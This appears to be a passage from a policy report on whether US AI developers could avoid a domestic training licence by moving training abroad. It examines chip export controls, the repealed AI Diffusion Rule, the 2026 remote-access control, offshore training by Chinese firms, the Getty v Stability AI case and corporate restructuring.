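Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced that it was moving staff or training out of the United States because of the June actions. Anthropic's two statements about them do not mention relocation. In the second, it promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, assign technical staff to work with government testers and set aside computing power for their research. By November, Anthropic had disclosed hundreds of billions of dollars in further spending commitments, mostly for computing. Either company could have changed its plans for future sites without saying so, but no such change has come to light.

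Both companies had good reason to wait rather than move. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was due to reach the public 13 days after it reached the first partners. If each model would otherwise have led the market for six months, the interruptions took up about 10 percent and 7 percent of that time, compared with half for a 90-day review. A developer could not have moved to another country in 19 days, let alone recovered the cost, and once the government reversed its decision, there was no longer a rule to avoid by moving.

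Anthropic was also unlikely to leave over the block. Days earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block the release of a model that outside testers found unacceptably risky. The company objected to how officials had used their power and asked for a law with clear and fair procedures. A developer that opposed licensing in principle might have responded differently to the same order.

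The federal government had restricted the release of finished models but did not require permission to train new ones. Anthropic could keep developing its next model while Fable was off the market, although the order barred some of its own researchers from using the current one. A licence required before training could stop that work and would give a developer a stronger reason to start its next training run abroad. The calm response in June 2026 is therefore better evidence about short release delays than about development licences.

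The ban on foreign employees might have done more damage if it had lasted. Rozenshtein explains that export controls on model weights would affect only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, but he expects lasting controls to make it very hard for American developers to recruit the foreign talent they need. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that as many as 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban shuts out most of the laboratories' engineers. That overstates the problem, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents.

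Anthropic could not have solved this by moving the affected researchers to London, because the controls also covered every location outside the United States. But the controls covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so those researchers could have joined another developer. A long ban could therefore have helped Anthropic's rivals at home and abroad, even if Anthropic never moved an office or a training run.

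## How far chip export controls limit training abroad

The June 2026 block applied export law to two finished models. Since 2022, the American government has used the same law to restrict the chips that developers need to train models, including chips that never enter the United States. An American developer that wanted to avoid a domestic licence by training abroad would need a large number of these chips at a foreign site. How much export law would hinder the developer depends mainly on where the site is and whether an American company is buying the chips.

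### How American law covers chips made abroad

The Export Administration Regulations govern trade in goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. They apply when a company ships a controlled item out of the United States, sends it from one foreign country to another, or passes it to someone else within a foreign country.

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but most are made in Taiwan. The regulations cover these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign-made product if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories depend on such equipment, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can still need an American licence.

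Whether a shipment needs an export licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with enough performance per square millimetre.

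The bureau first required licences for advanced chips going to China in October 2022. A year later it added dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also began requiring a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the buyer operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway therefore needs a licence for chips that a Norwegian company can buy without one. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the headquarters requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

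None of these controls limited how many chips an American developer could install in a friendly country.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that divided countries into three tiers.

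| Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Norway | No licence for companies from this group that certified compliance with certain conditions | No licence for companies from this group that met security standards |
| Most others, including Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states | Licences available up to a national limit | Licences usually refused, except that companies from the first group needed none if they met the standards |
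| Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China | Licences usually refused | Licences usually refused |

Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The bureau would normally approve applications up to that limit and refuse any beyond it. A government that promised to protect the chips could get up to double the limit. A single buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

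Companies approved as "validated end users" could build more because their chips did not count towards the national limit, according to an FAQ from the Bureau of Industry and Security. An approved company from the middle group could hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in one country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau meant these limits to stay about a year behind the cluster that a frontier developer would need. In the last quarter of 2026, the limit would have been about 270,000 H100s, a little over a quarter of the capacity at OpenAI's site in Abilene.

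Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could get a broader approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau. In return, they could install no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside those 19 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. An approved American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

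An approved American company with chips equal to one million H100s could have installed up to 500,000 abroad, including no more than 250,000 outside the partner countries and no more than 70,000 in a country such as the Emirates. Under the same assumption as for the Norwegian site, those 70,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 41 days. The rule would have kept most of the company's chips in the United States and partner countries, but the company could still have carried out a very large training run in the Gulf.

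The rule was nevertheless the closest the United States has come to a direct cap on offshore training. Two details made the cap looser for developers than the percentages suggest. It applied only to companies that sought the broader approval, which an American company building only in Norway or Britain would not have needed. It also counted the chips that a company, its parent and its subsidiaries owned. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use chips that belong to companies such as Amazon and Oracle, so those owners would have had to keep half of their computing power in the United States, but a developer could have trained entirely on the half abroad.

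This looseness was partly deliberate. The bureau had concluded that American developers "may need to build large clusters" abroad for the United States to keep its lead. The bureau wanted to keep the largest clusters out of places where China might gain access to the chips, and was not trying to enforce a domestic safety law.

### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also added model weights to the list of controlled technologies for the first time, under classification 4E091. It covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. It placed no new restriction on customers who used a model over the internet.

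The control extended to models trained abroad on chips covered by American export law, so American law would govern what the developers did with the weights. The bureau justified this by arguing that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

Training offshore would therefore not have exempted a developer from this part of American law. But the control governed who could hold the finished weights and how securely. An American company did not need permission to begin a training run, and it could store the weights in most countries without a licence if it met the security standards. The control would also not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, which were below the threshold.

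### Suspension and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation".

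The Diffusion Rule formally remained in place for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that companies could not be sure during this time whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied. The bureau formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, removing its limits on computing power and its classification for model weights. But the bureau kept the worldwide scope that the rule had given to the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so American law can still apply to a Taiwanese-made chip in any country.

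The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows whether it would have made American companies keep half of their computing power at home. Most of the largest sites are in the United States anyway, so the requirement might have made little difference at first. It would have mattered more if a strict domestic licence had later given developers a reason to put new chips abroad.

### Licences for five more countries

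The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the old rule and added new controls. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau thinks buyers are more likely than normal to divert chips elsewhere. It also restricts foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

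The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly and the first reporting cycle began on 1 December, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that recommends Nvidia shares.

The table shows who now needs a licence to install advanced chips in different places.

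| Location of the chips | American company | Local company | Company with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Norway or Japan | No | No | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No, but the exporter must report | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These controls hinder foreign companies more than an American developer that chooses to train abroad. If an American developer and a Malaysian one each ordered 50,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia, the American company's supplier would have to file reports, while the Malaysian company's supplier would have to apply for a licence, wait for a decision and perhaps accept conditions. Gayed approves of this difference and writes that the rule "explicitly favors U.S.-headquartered companies over foreign competitors".

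If the United States licensed only training on its own territory, today's chip controls would not stop an American developer from avoiding the licensing requirement by training in Norway or Malaysia. Reporting conditions would at least let the government learn of new chips going to Malaysia, but no such conditions apply to chips going to Norway.

The exclusion discourages some kinds of relocation, because a company loses it if its ultimate parent is no longer American. A developer that built a data centre in Singapore would need a licence for new chips there if it had moved its headquarters to Singapore, but not if it had kept them in San Francisco.

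### The terms for Gulf projects

The exclusion for American companies covers only the five added countries, not the Gulf. Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia need a licence whoever buys them, so the US government can set terms for each project.

Interest from these two countries was one reason for the Diffusion Rule, according to Jenner & Block. After suspending it, the Trump administration negotiated with them directly. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Microsoft received licences that September to ship more chips to its own data centres in the Emirates.

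In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The publicly known terms, including the Emirati promises about China and American investment, do not require developers to test the models they train in either country.

A GB300 does roughly as much computation as two and a half H100s, so 35,000 of them equal almost 90,000 H100s. This is well above the 50,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire country through ordinary licences by 2027, although G42 could have sought a higher limit as an approved company. Under the same assumptions as before, 35,000 GB300s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

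The United States could use export licences for chips sent to the Gulf to prevent developers from evading a domestic AI law, for example by requiring every frontier model trained at a site to meet American standards. So far it has used the licences to win investment and limit Chinese influence. A government that wants Gulf investment may be reluctant to add a condition that would make the data centres less attractive to customers.

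### Where the controls are weak

The controls depend heavily on officials' decisions. The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Johnson notes that the Commerce Department issued the November rule as "interim final," which let it skip much of the normal process, including public comment beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau will have to enforce it.

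Officials can also loosen controls. In January 2026 the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for selling certain chips to China, including a cap on shipments of each product at 50 percent of the amount sold for use in the United States. In May the government granted licences for Nvidia's H200, an older chip. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history.

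This discretion makes a foreign data centre a riskier investment, since the government could cut off new chips before the developer has finished the site. It also makes export controls a poor substitute for a licensing law. A president could use them to pursue a trade deal, or relax them for a company with good connections, while domestic safety rules stayed the same.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. According to Roll Call, advanced chips have reached China through third countries. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to include location tracking and exporters to report chips that end up in the wrong place. A House committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March.

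Smuggling matters more for foreign rivals than for an American developer trying to avoid a licence. A company such as Anthropic has auditors, investors and suppliers who would notice a secret frontier cluster. It would also have little reason to smuggle chips into Norway or Malaysia, because it can send them there legally.

Chips made in China offer another way around the controls. When the bureau suspended the Diffusion Rule, it warned that buying or using certain advanced Chinese chips could bring substantial criminal and administrative penalties. That threat may deter American developers anywhere, but it will do little to deter Chinese ones. On paper, Huawei's site at Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over five weeks if the company's own chips worked together as efficiently as Nvidia's. This is evidence that Chinese developers can cross a legal threshold, but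 weaker evidence that they can match the largest American clusters.

### Whether the controls could enforce a domestic licence

Supporters of using chip controls to enforce a domestic AI licence base their case on developers' need for advanced chips. The bureau did the same in 2025, when it argued that export controls could "effectively regulate" the spread of advanced models. The government could require any American company sending chips abroad to promise to get a domestic licence for the large models it trained on them. If the company broke its promise, officials could refuse it further shipments.

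The United States would have to change its rules to tie chip exports to AI licences, because American companies need no export licence in many of the countries where they might train. The Diffusion Rule shows that officials can draft a worldwide requirement with exceptions. But its legal basis was national security and foreign policy, the purposes for which Congress authorised export controls in 2018. A company could challenge a rule that used export controls mainly to enforce consumer or workplace protections. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the link between chips and AI licences into the licensing law.

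Even then, the threat would apply mainly to future chips, unless the new law also covered how developers used the ones they had already installed abroad.

Opponents reply that tighter controls encourage other countries to stop depending on American technology. In April 2025 seven Republican senators warned that the Diffusion Rule would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or lead them to develop their own. In September 2026 industry groups made a similar argument against Cotton's tracking bill, writing that even "creating the impression" of more government control over American technology was harmful. Anthropic did not join the lobbying, but the groups' members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, which have a commercial interest in fewer restrictions.

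Recent sales to China give some support to this warning, but they are hard to interpret. Nvidia earned less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from H200 sales there, and said the new licences had attracted little interest. Chinese buyers may have found substitutes, but the American conditions or pressure from their own government may also have put them off.

Congress is considering a bill that would slow the development of substitutes by restricting the equipment that Chinese factories use. Under the bill, the United States would ask allied countries to adopt matching controls and apply American controls to their equipment makers if they refused. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes machines that print circuits onto chips.

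The warning that foreign buyers will turn to substitutes applies much more strongly to limits on what foreign countries can buy than to a condition for American developers. A Malaysian company has a reason to consider Huawei if Washington rations its Nvidia chips, but not if Washington only requires an American company training nearby to follow American safety rules. This narrower condition would make offshore training less useful as a way to avoid a domestic licence.

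## Training on rented computers in other countries

A developer can train a model abroad without exporting any chips by renting a cluster that another company has already installed there. The developer and the chips are then in different countries, and the company that owns the chips may be headquartered in a third.

Renting also makes it cheap to send a single run abroad. Suppose a developer rents 32,500 H100 chips for 90 days at an invented price of $2 per chip per hour. At 400 trillion operations a second each, the chips complete slightly more than 10^26 operations, and the rental costs about $140 million. If a foreign cluster costs 10 percent more than a domestic one, the developer pays an extra $14 million to train outside a place-of-training rule, far less than the $500 million imagined earlier for sending training runs abroad. The developer must still find a large enough cluster available,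 which is difficult while computing power is scarce.

### Why American export law did not cover renting

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Singapore could therefore rent advanced chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to buy them. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies organised their compliance work around this understanding for nearly twenty years.

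### Chinese developers in Singapore and Malaysia

The best-documented case of a law moving AI training abroad involves Chinese developers and American chip controls. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The report, which The Irish Times republished as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), relies on two people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said offshore training had increased steadily after April 2025, when the American government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

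The Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. A data-centre operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" for companies that wanted the best chips, and said the arrangements were legal. The clusters typically used chips from Nvidia's H100 and older A100 families, according to TechSpot. In another deal, according to eeNews Europe, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access through Indonesia to newer Nvidia systems worth about $100 million.

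These companies moved their training to obtain chips, not to escape safety rules. Access to much better hardware is worth far more to a developer than a 1 percent saving on compliance, so the case is weak evidence that a licence would drive training abroad. It is better evidence that training can move quickly, because when the report appeared, about seven months after the H20 restriction, two of China's largest technology companies were training their latest models abroad without having moved their headquarters.

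They could do this within months because the data centres already existed. Chinese demand had driven a building boom in Singapore and Malaysia, and many of the new sites held high-end Nvidia chips. The Financial Times gave no figures for the size of the runs or the share of training that moved, so we can't tell whether a run as large as those of the leading American companies could have moved as quickly.

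DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, kept its training in China. It had built a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans took effect and was working with Huawei on Chinese replacements. Its choice suggests that developers with enough computing power at home have less reason to rent abroad. The largest American developers are also in that situation.

Chinese law also keeps some work at home. The technology companies may not send private data out of the country, so they must adapt a model to a Chinese client's own data inside China. A licensing government could use a similar data rule to keep some projects. Such a rule would be much less effective for pretraining, which relies heavily on text that developers can collect from anywhere.

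### The remote-access control

On 19 November 2026 the American government closed much of the gap that Alibaba and ByteDance had used. The rule that introduced chip licences for Malaysia and four other countries also restricted chip supplies to data centres in any foreign country. A supplier now needs a licence to send them advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries, including China. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking who will use the computing power.

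The control uses the same ultimate-parent test as the control on chip sales, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The bureau describes the new control as "a logical extension" of the existing ones.

The control also covers how chips are used after their sale. If a Norwegian data centre bought chips to serve local businesses and a year later began renting many of them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator would then need an American licence, even though no chip had moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

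Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will consider applications case by case, so some existing arrangements may continue. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance, which created TikTok, could presumably still rent chips abroad to recommend videos, but its supplier would need a licence if ByteDance rented enough of them to train a large language model.

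The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so its effect on Chinese training is still unknown. Enforcement will depend partly on the countries that host the data centres. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

American officials will also need to distinguish ordinary renting from smuggling. They suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The criminal investigation was still open in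 November 2026. Even with Singapore's cooperation and Nvidia's sales records, establishing where the chips went has taken years.

### How much training fits under the threshold

The control applies when a data centre provides such customers with more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

Models usually train with sixteen-bit numbers, which an H100 can process at about 990 trillion operations a second, half its eight-bit rate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they run at 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and need 386 days to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters.

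| Rented computing power (TPP) | Equivalent in H100s | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 760 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 120 million | 7,600 | 39 days | 386 days |
| 514 million | 32,500 | 9 days | 90 days |

Training with eight-bit numbers would halve these times if the chips stayed equally busy, but a run of 10^26 operations at the threshold would still take more than five years. The control therefore begins far below the scale of frontier training. Smaller projects remain possible without a licence. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model that Koonin described would take about eight months on 760 chips.

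The American limit measures how fast the rented chips can compute, whereas the thresholds in AI laws measure how many operations a training run uses in total. A data centre operator can therefore check the limit when signing the contract, without knowing what the customer will train. But the limit can also apply to a customer that wants 1,000 chips for ordinary business software.

The threshold covers linked data centres as well as single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites on a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese developer 400 H100s at each of three sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined total of about 19 million TPP exceeds it, and the operator's supplier needs a licence.

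Counting linked sites together matters more as developers spread their clusters across several data centres. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres. How to decide which sites are linked is still unsettled, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the question with the bureau before the public comment period ends in January 2027.

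### Bills on cloud customers

The November control applies to chips in foreign data centres. Congress is also considering how to treat Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the US government extend export controls to the use of American technology over a network. Officials could control remote access to an item if its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not become law by mid-November. An earlier version passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

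The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would not apply to an American developer that rents computers abroad, because it defines remote access as access "by a foreign person" from somewhere other than the item's location. An engineer in San Francisco who starts a training run in Norway for an American company falls outside that definition, even though the engineer uses the same kind of connection as one in Shanghai.

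Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to deal with a narrower problem. Existing law prevents cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, so a provider that suspects misuse may not know whether it can report its suspicion. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the bill as letting providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. Moolenaar said the bill would "require" providers to verify their users' identity, which goes much further than voluntary reporting.

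Governments have tried several other ways to make providers identify their customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for reports on foreigners' use of American cloud services. The conditions for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the buyer to screen its customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from the embargoed countries to identify their end users.

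Identity checks would do much less to enforce a domestic AI licence. A Norwegian provider renting computers to a large American developer already knows who its customer is, because the two have signed a contract. The American regulator would need to know how much computing power the developer had rented and whether it had a licence for the training run. Heim and colleagues' proposal to have providers check customers' licences would supply this information, which none of these American measures requires.

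### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British copyright case shows how a rule that depends on where training takes place can fail against a domestic company. Getty Images, a photograph licensing company, sued Stability AI, the London company that trains its models abroad, for using its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of any training in Britain and dropped its training claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. A related claim about Getty's database rights also failed.

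Getty still had an argument based on import. British law forbids a company to import or deal in an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if it had been done in Britain. If the court had agreed that this made the weights an infringing copy, Getty could have used a rule about copying in Britain against a model trained elsewhere, and the rule would in effect have become a condition on access to the British market.

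The High Court rejected the import claim in November 2025 because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge later allowed Getty to appeal, writing that the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty was due to present its case to the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

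If Getty wins its appeal, copyright owners may be able to act against companies that bring foreign-trained models into Britain. The appeal will not settle whether training inside Britain infringes copyright. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Getty had withdrawn that claim, so the judge had her order record that the court made no decision on it.

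A licensing law could avoid both difficulties Getty faced. A regulator could require developers to declare where they trained their models, instead of having to find evidence of it as Getty did. Parliament could also write the law to cover British companies wherever they trained, unlike the law Getty relied on, which was about copying in Britain. The case does not show that Stability AI went abroad to escape copyright law.

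### Whether a home licence would cover a run abroad

Suppose the United States requires a licence for training runs above 10^26 operations, and a developer in San Francisco rents a cluster in Norway for one such run. Whether the developer needs the licence depends on the law's basis for jurisdiction.

If the law covers only training on American territory, an American developer that trains on rented computers abroad does not need a licence, although a Norwegian company that rented chips in Texas would. Congress could narrow this gap by defining training to include directing a run from inside the United States. To avoid the licence, the developer would then need a team abroad to run the training as well as a rented cluster. Assembling that team would take longer and cost more than signing a lease, although a company with an office in London might already have enough of the right people.

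If the law covers companies with American headquarters, the developer needs a licence for the Norwegian run just as it would for one in Texas. It could hardly hide the run, because a rental bill of more than $100 million would appear in its accounts. The regulator could demand the contract and training records from managers in San Francisco without Norway's help. It could not enter the Norwegian data centre or switch off the machines, so it would have to rely on fines and other penalties against the company at home. These should be enough for a developer with large American assets, as long as the law holds that company, rather than a foreign affiliate, responsible for the run.

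A condition on market access would apply once the developer offered the finished model to Americans. This works as well for a deployment licence as it would if the model were trained in Texas, but it comes late for a development licence, because the training run is already over. Congress could strengthen the condition by barring from the market any model whose developer did not get permission before training began. A company that intended to sell the model at home would then have a reason to apply before starting the run in Norway, but a company that wanted the model only for its own research would not.

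The United States could also act through the supply of chips. The remote-access control shows that American law can make a foreign data centre's chip purchases depend on who its customers are. The government could adapt this control so that suppliers needed an export licence to sell chips to any data centre that rented frontier-scale computing power to an American developer without a training licence. The data centre would then check the developer's licence to protect its supply of chips.

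Most of the existing rules would suit this purpose, including the ultimate-parent test, the provision on linked sites and the duty to seek a licence when a data centre's customers change. The threshold would have to be much higher than 12 million TPP, which would cover many businesses that will never train a frontier model. A limit of 514 million TPP would cover any cluster able to complete a run of 10^26 operations within 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed. It would not cover clusters that needed longer, but a developer that took six months over each run to stay below the limit would lose more time than it would lose to a three-month review.

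Other countries that want to license frontier training can't easily copy this last approach. Britain, for example, has far less power than the United States to withhold chips from a data centre in Malaysia.

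## Foreign subsidiaries and moving a company's headquarters

Renting computers in Norway does not free an American developer from a licensing law based on the location of its headquarters. To escape such a law, the developer would have to change its corporate structure. It could have a foreign subsidiary do the training, or put a new foreign company at the top of its ownership chain. Its founders could also leave and start another company abroad.

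### What each structure changes

A subsidiary is legally a separate company, so a parent is not usually liable when its subsidiary breaks a rule. American courts make an exception when the parent itself did what the rule forbids. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable if it managed the polluting operations at its subsidiary's plant. By the same reasoning, a parent whose engineers in San Francisco designed and supervised a Norwegian subsidiary's training run could be liable, if the licensing law applied to companies that direct training abroad.

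Shareholders create a new foreign parent by exchanging their shares in the American company for shares in a foreign one, which then owns the American company. The staff and data centres can stay where they are, but federal agencies generally may not award contracts to a company that has reincorporated abroad this way.

Founders who start a new company abroad make the cleanest legal break but take the least with them. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor, so founders could freely leave an employer there. Trade secret law would still forbid them to take the employer's model weights or code. Mistral's founders worked for Google DeepMind and Meta before starting the company in Paris in 2023.

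| | Foreign subsidiary trains the models | New foreign parent | Founders start again abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The subsidiary answers for its own breaches, and the parent may too if it directed the run | The American company stays liable, but its new parent usually is not | The new company does not take on the old one's liabilities |
| Model weights | The subsidiary may own them, but the parent controls the subsidiary | Stay with the American company unless it transfers them | Stay with the old company |
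| Staff | The subsidiary must hire or transfer some | Can all stay | Only those who resign and follow |
| Contracts | The subsidiary needs its own, perhaps with the parent's guarantee | Continue, unless a change of control lets the other side withdraw | Stay with the old company |
| Customers | Keep dealing with the parent | Mostly stay, except federal agencies | The new company must win its own |

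Some employees will refuse to move even when they would keep the same employer. The Information reported that HeyGen, a Los Angeles start-up that makes AI avatars, began moving its China-based engineers to Canada, and that those who did not want to go resigned.

### How laws look through corporate structure

Legislators can write a law so that changing a company's corporate structure makes little difference. For example, the ultimate-parent test in American chip rules already covers foreign subsidiaries. But a developer might avoid a similar test in a licensing law by creating a foreign parent company.

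In 2025 the United States tried a test based on ownership shares. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Listed companies could often buy through unlisted subsidiaries. On 30 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones.

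The affiliates rule added stakes together and counted indirect ownership. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a chip buyer and another owned 20 percent, the rule covered the buyer. It also covered the buyer if a listed company owned half of a holding company that owned half of the buyer, even though the listed company's effective share was a quarter.

The rule lasted about six weeks. The bureau suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). The rule would have returned automatically a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. The separate ultimate-parent test for advanced chips stayed in force throughout.

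Companies can avoid a fixed ownership threshold by staying just below it. Suppose an American developer owned 49 percent of a Norwegian training company and a friendly investor owned the rest. A 50 percent threshold would not cover the Norwegian company, even if it depended on the developer for its engineers and code.

A test based on control could cover this arrangement. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the test China uses to review foreign investment. A foreign investor has control if it owns more than half of a company, has enough votes to materially influence major decisions, or can otherwise materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. But companies can't always tell in advance whether the test covers them.

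California's SB 53 adds together the revenues of affiliated companies when applying its $500 million threshold, so a developer could not avoid the law's heaviest duties by moving its training to a subsidiary with no revenue. Companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. The law also covers companies that initiate the training of a frontier model, so it might apply to a parent that ordered a training run as well as to the subsidiary that carried it out. The EU's AI Act addresses this arrangement more directly, because its definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it.

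### Manus's move from China to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as research with little human help. Its engineers built the early version at a Beijing company founded in 2022. According to an analysis published by the legal guide Chambers, Manus's founders set up a Singapore company around 2023, and in mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese employees to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

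On 29 December 2025 Manus, formally a Singaporean company, announced that it was joining the American company Meta. Press estimates put the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said the start-up would shut down its remaining operations in China.

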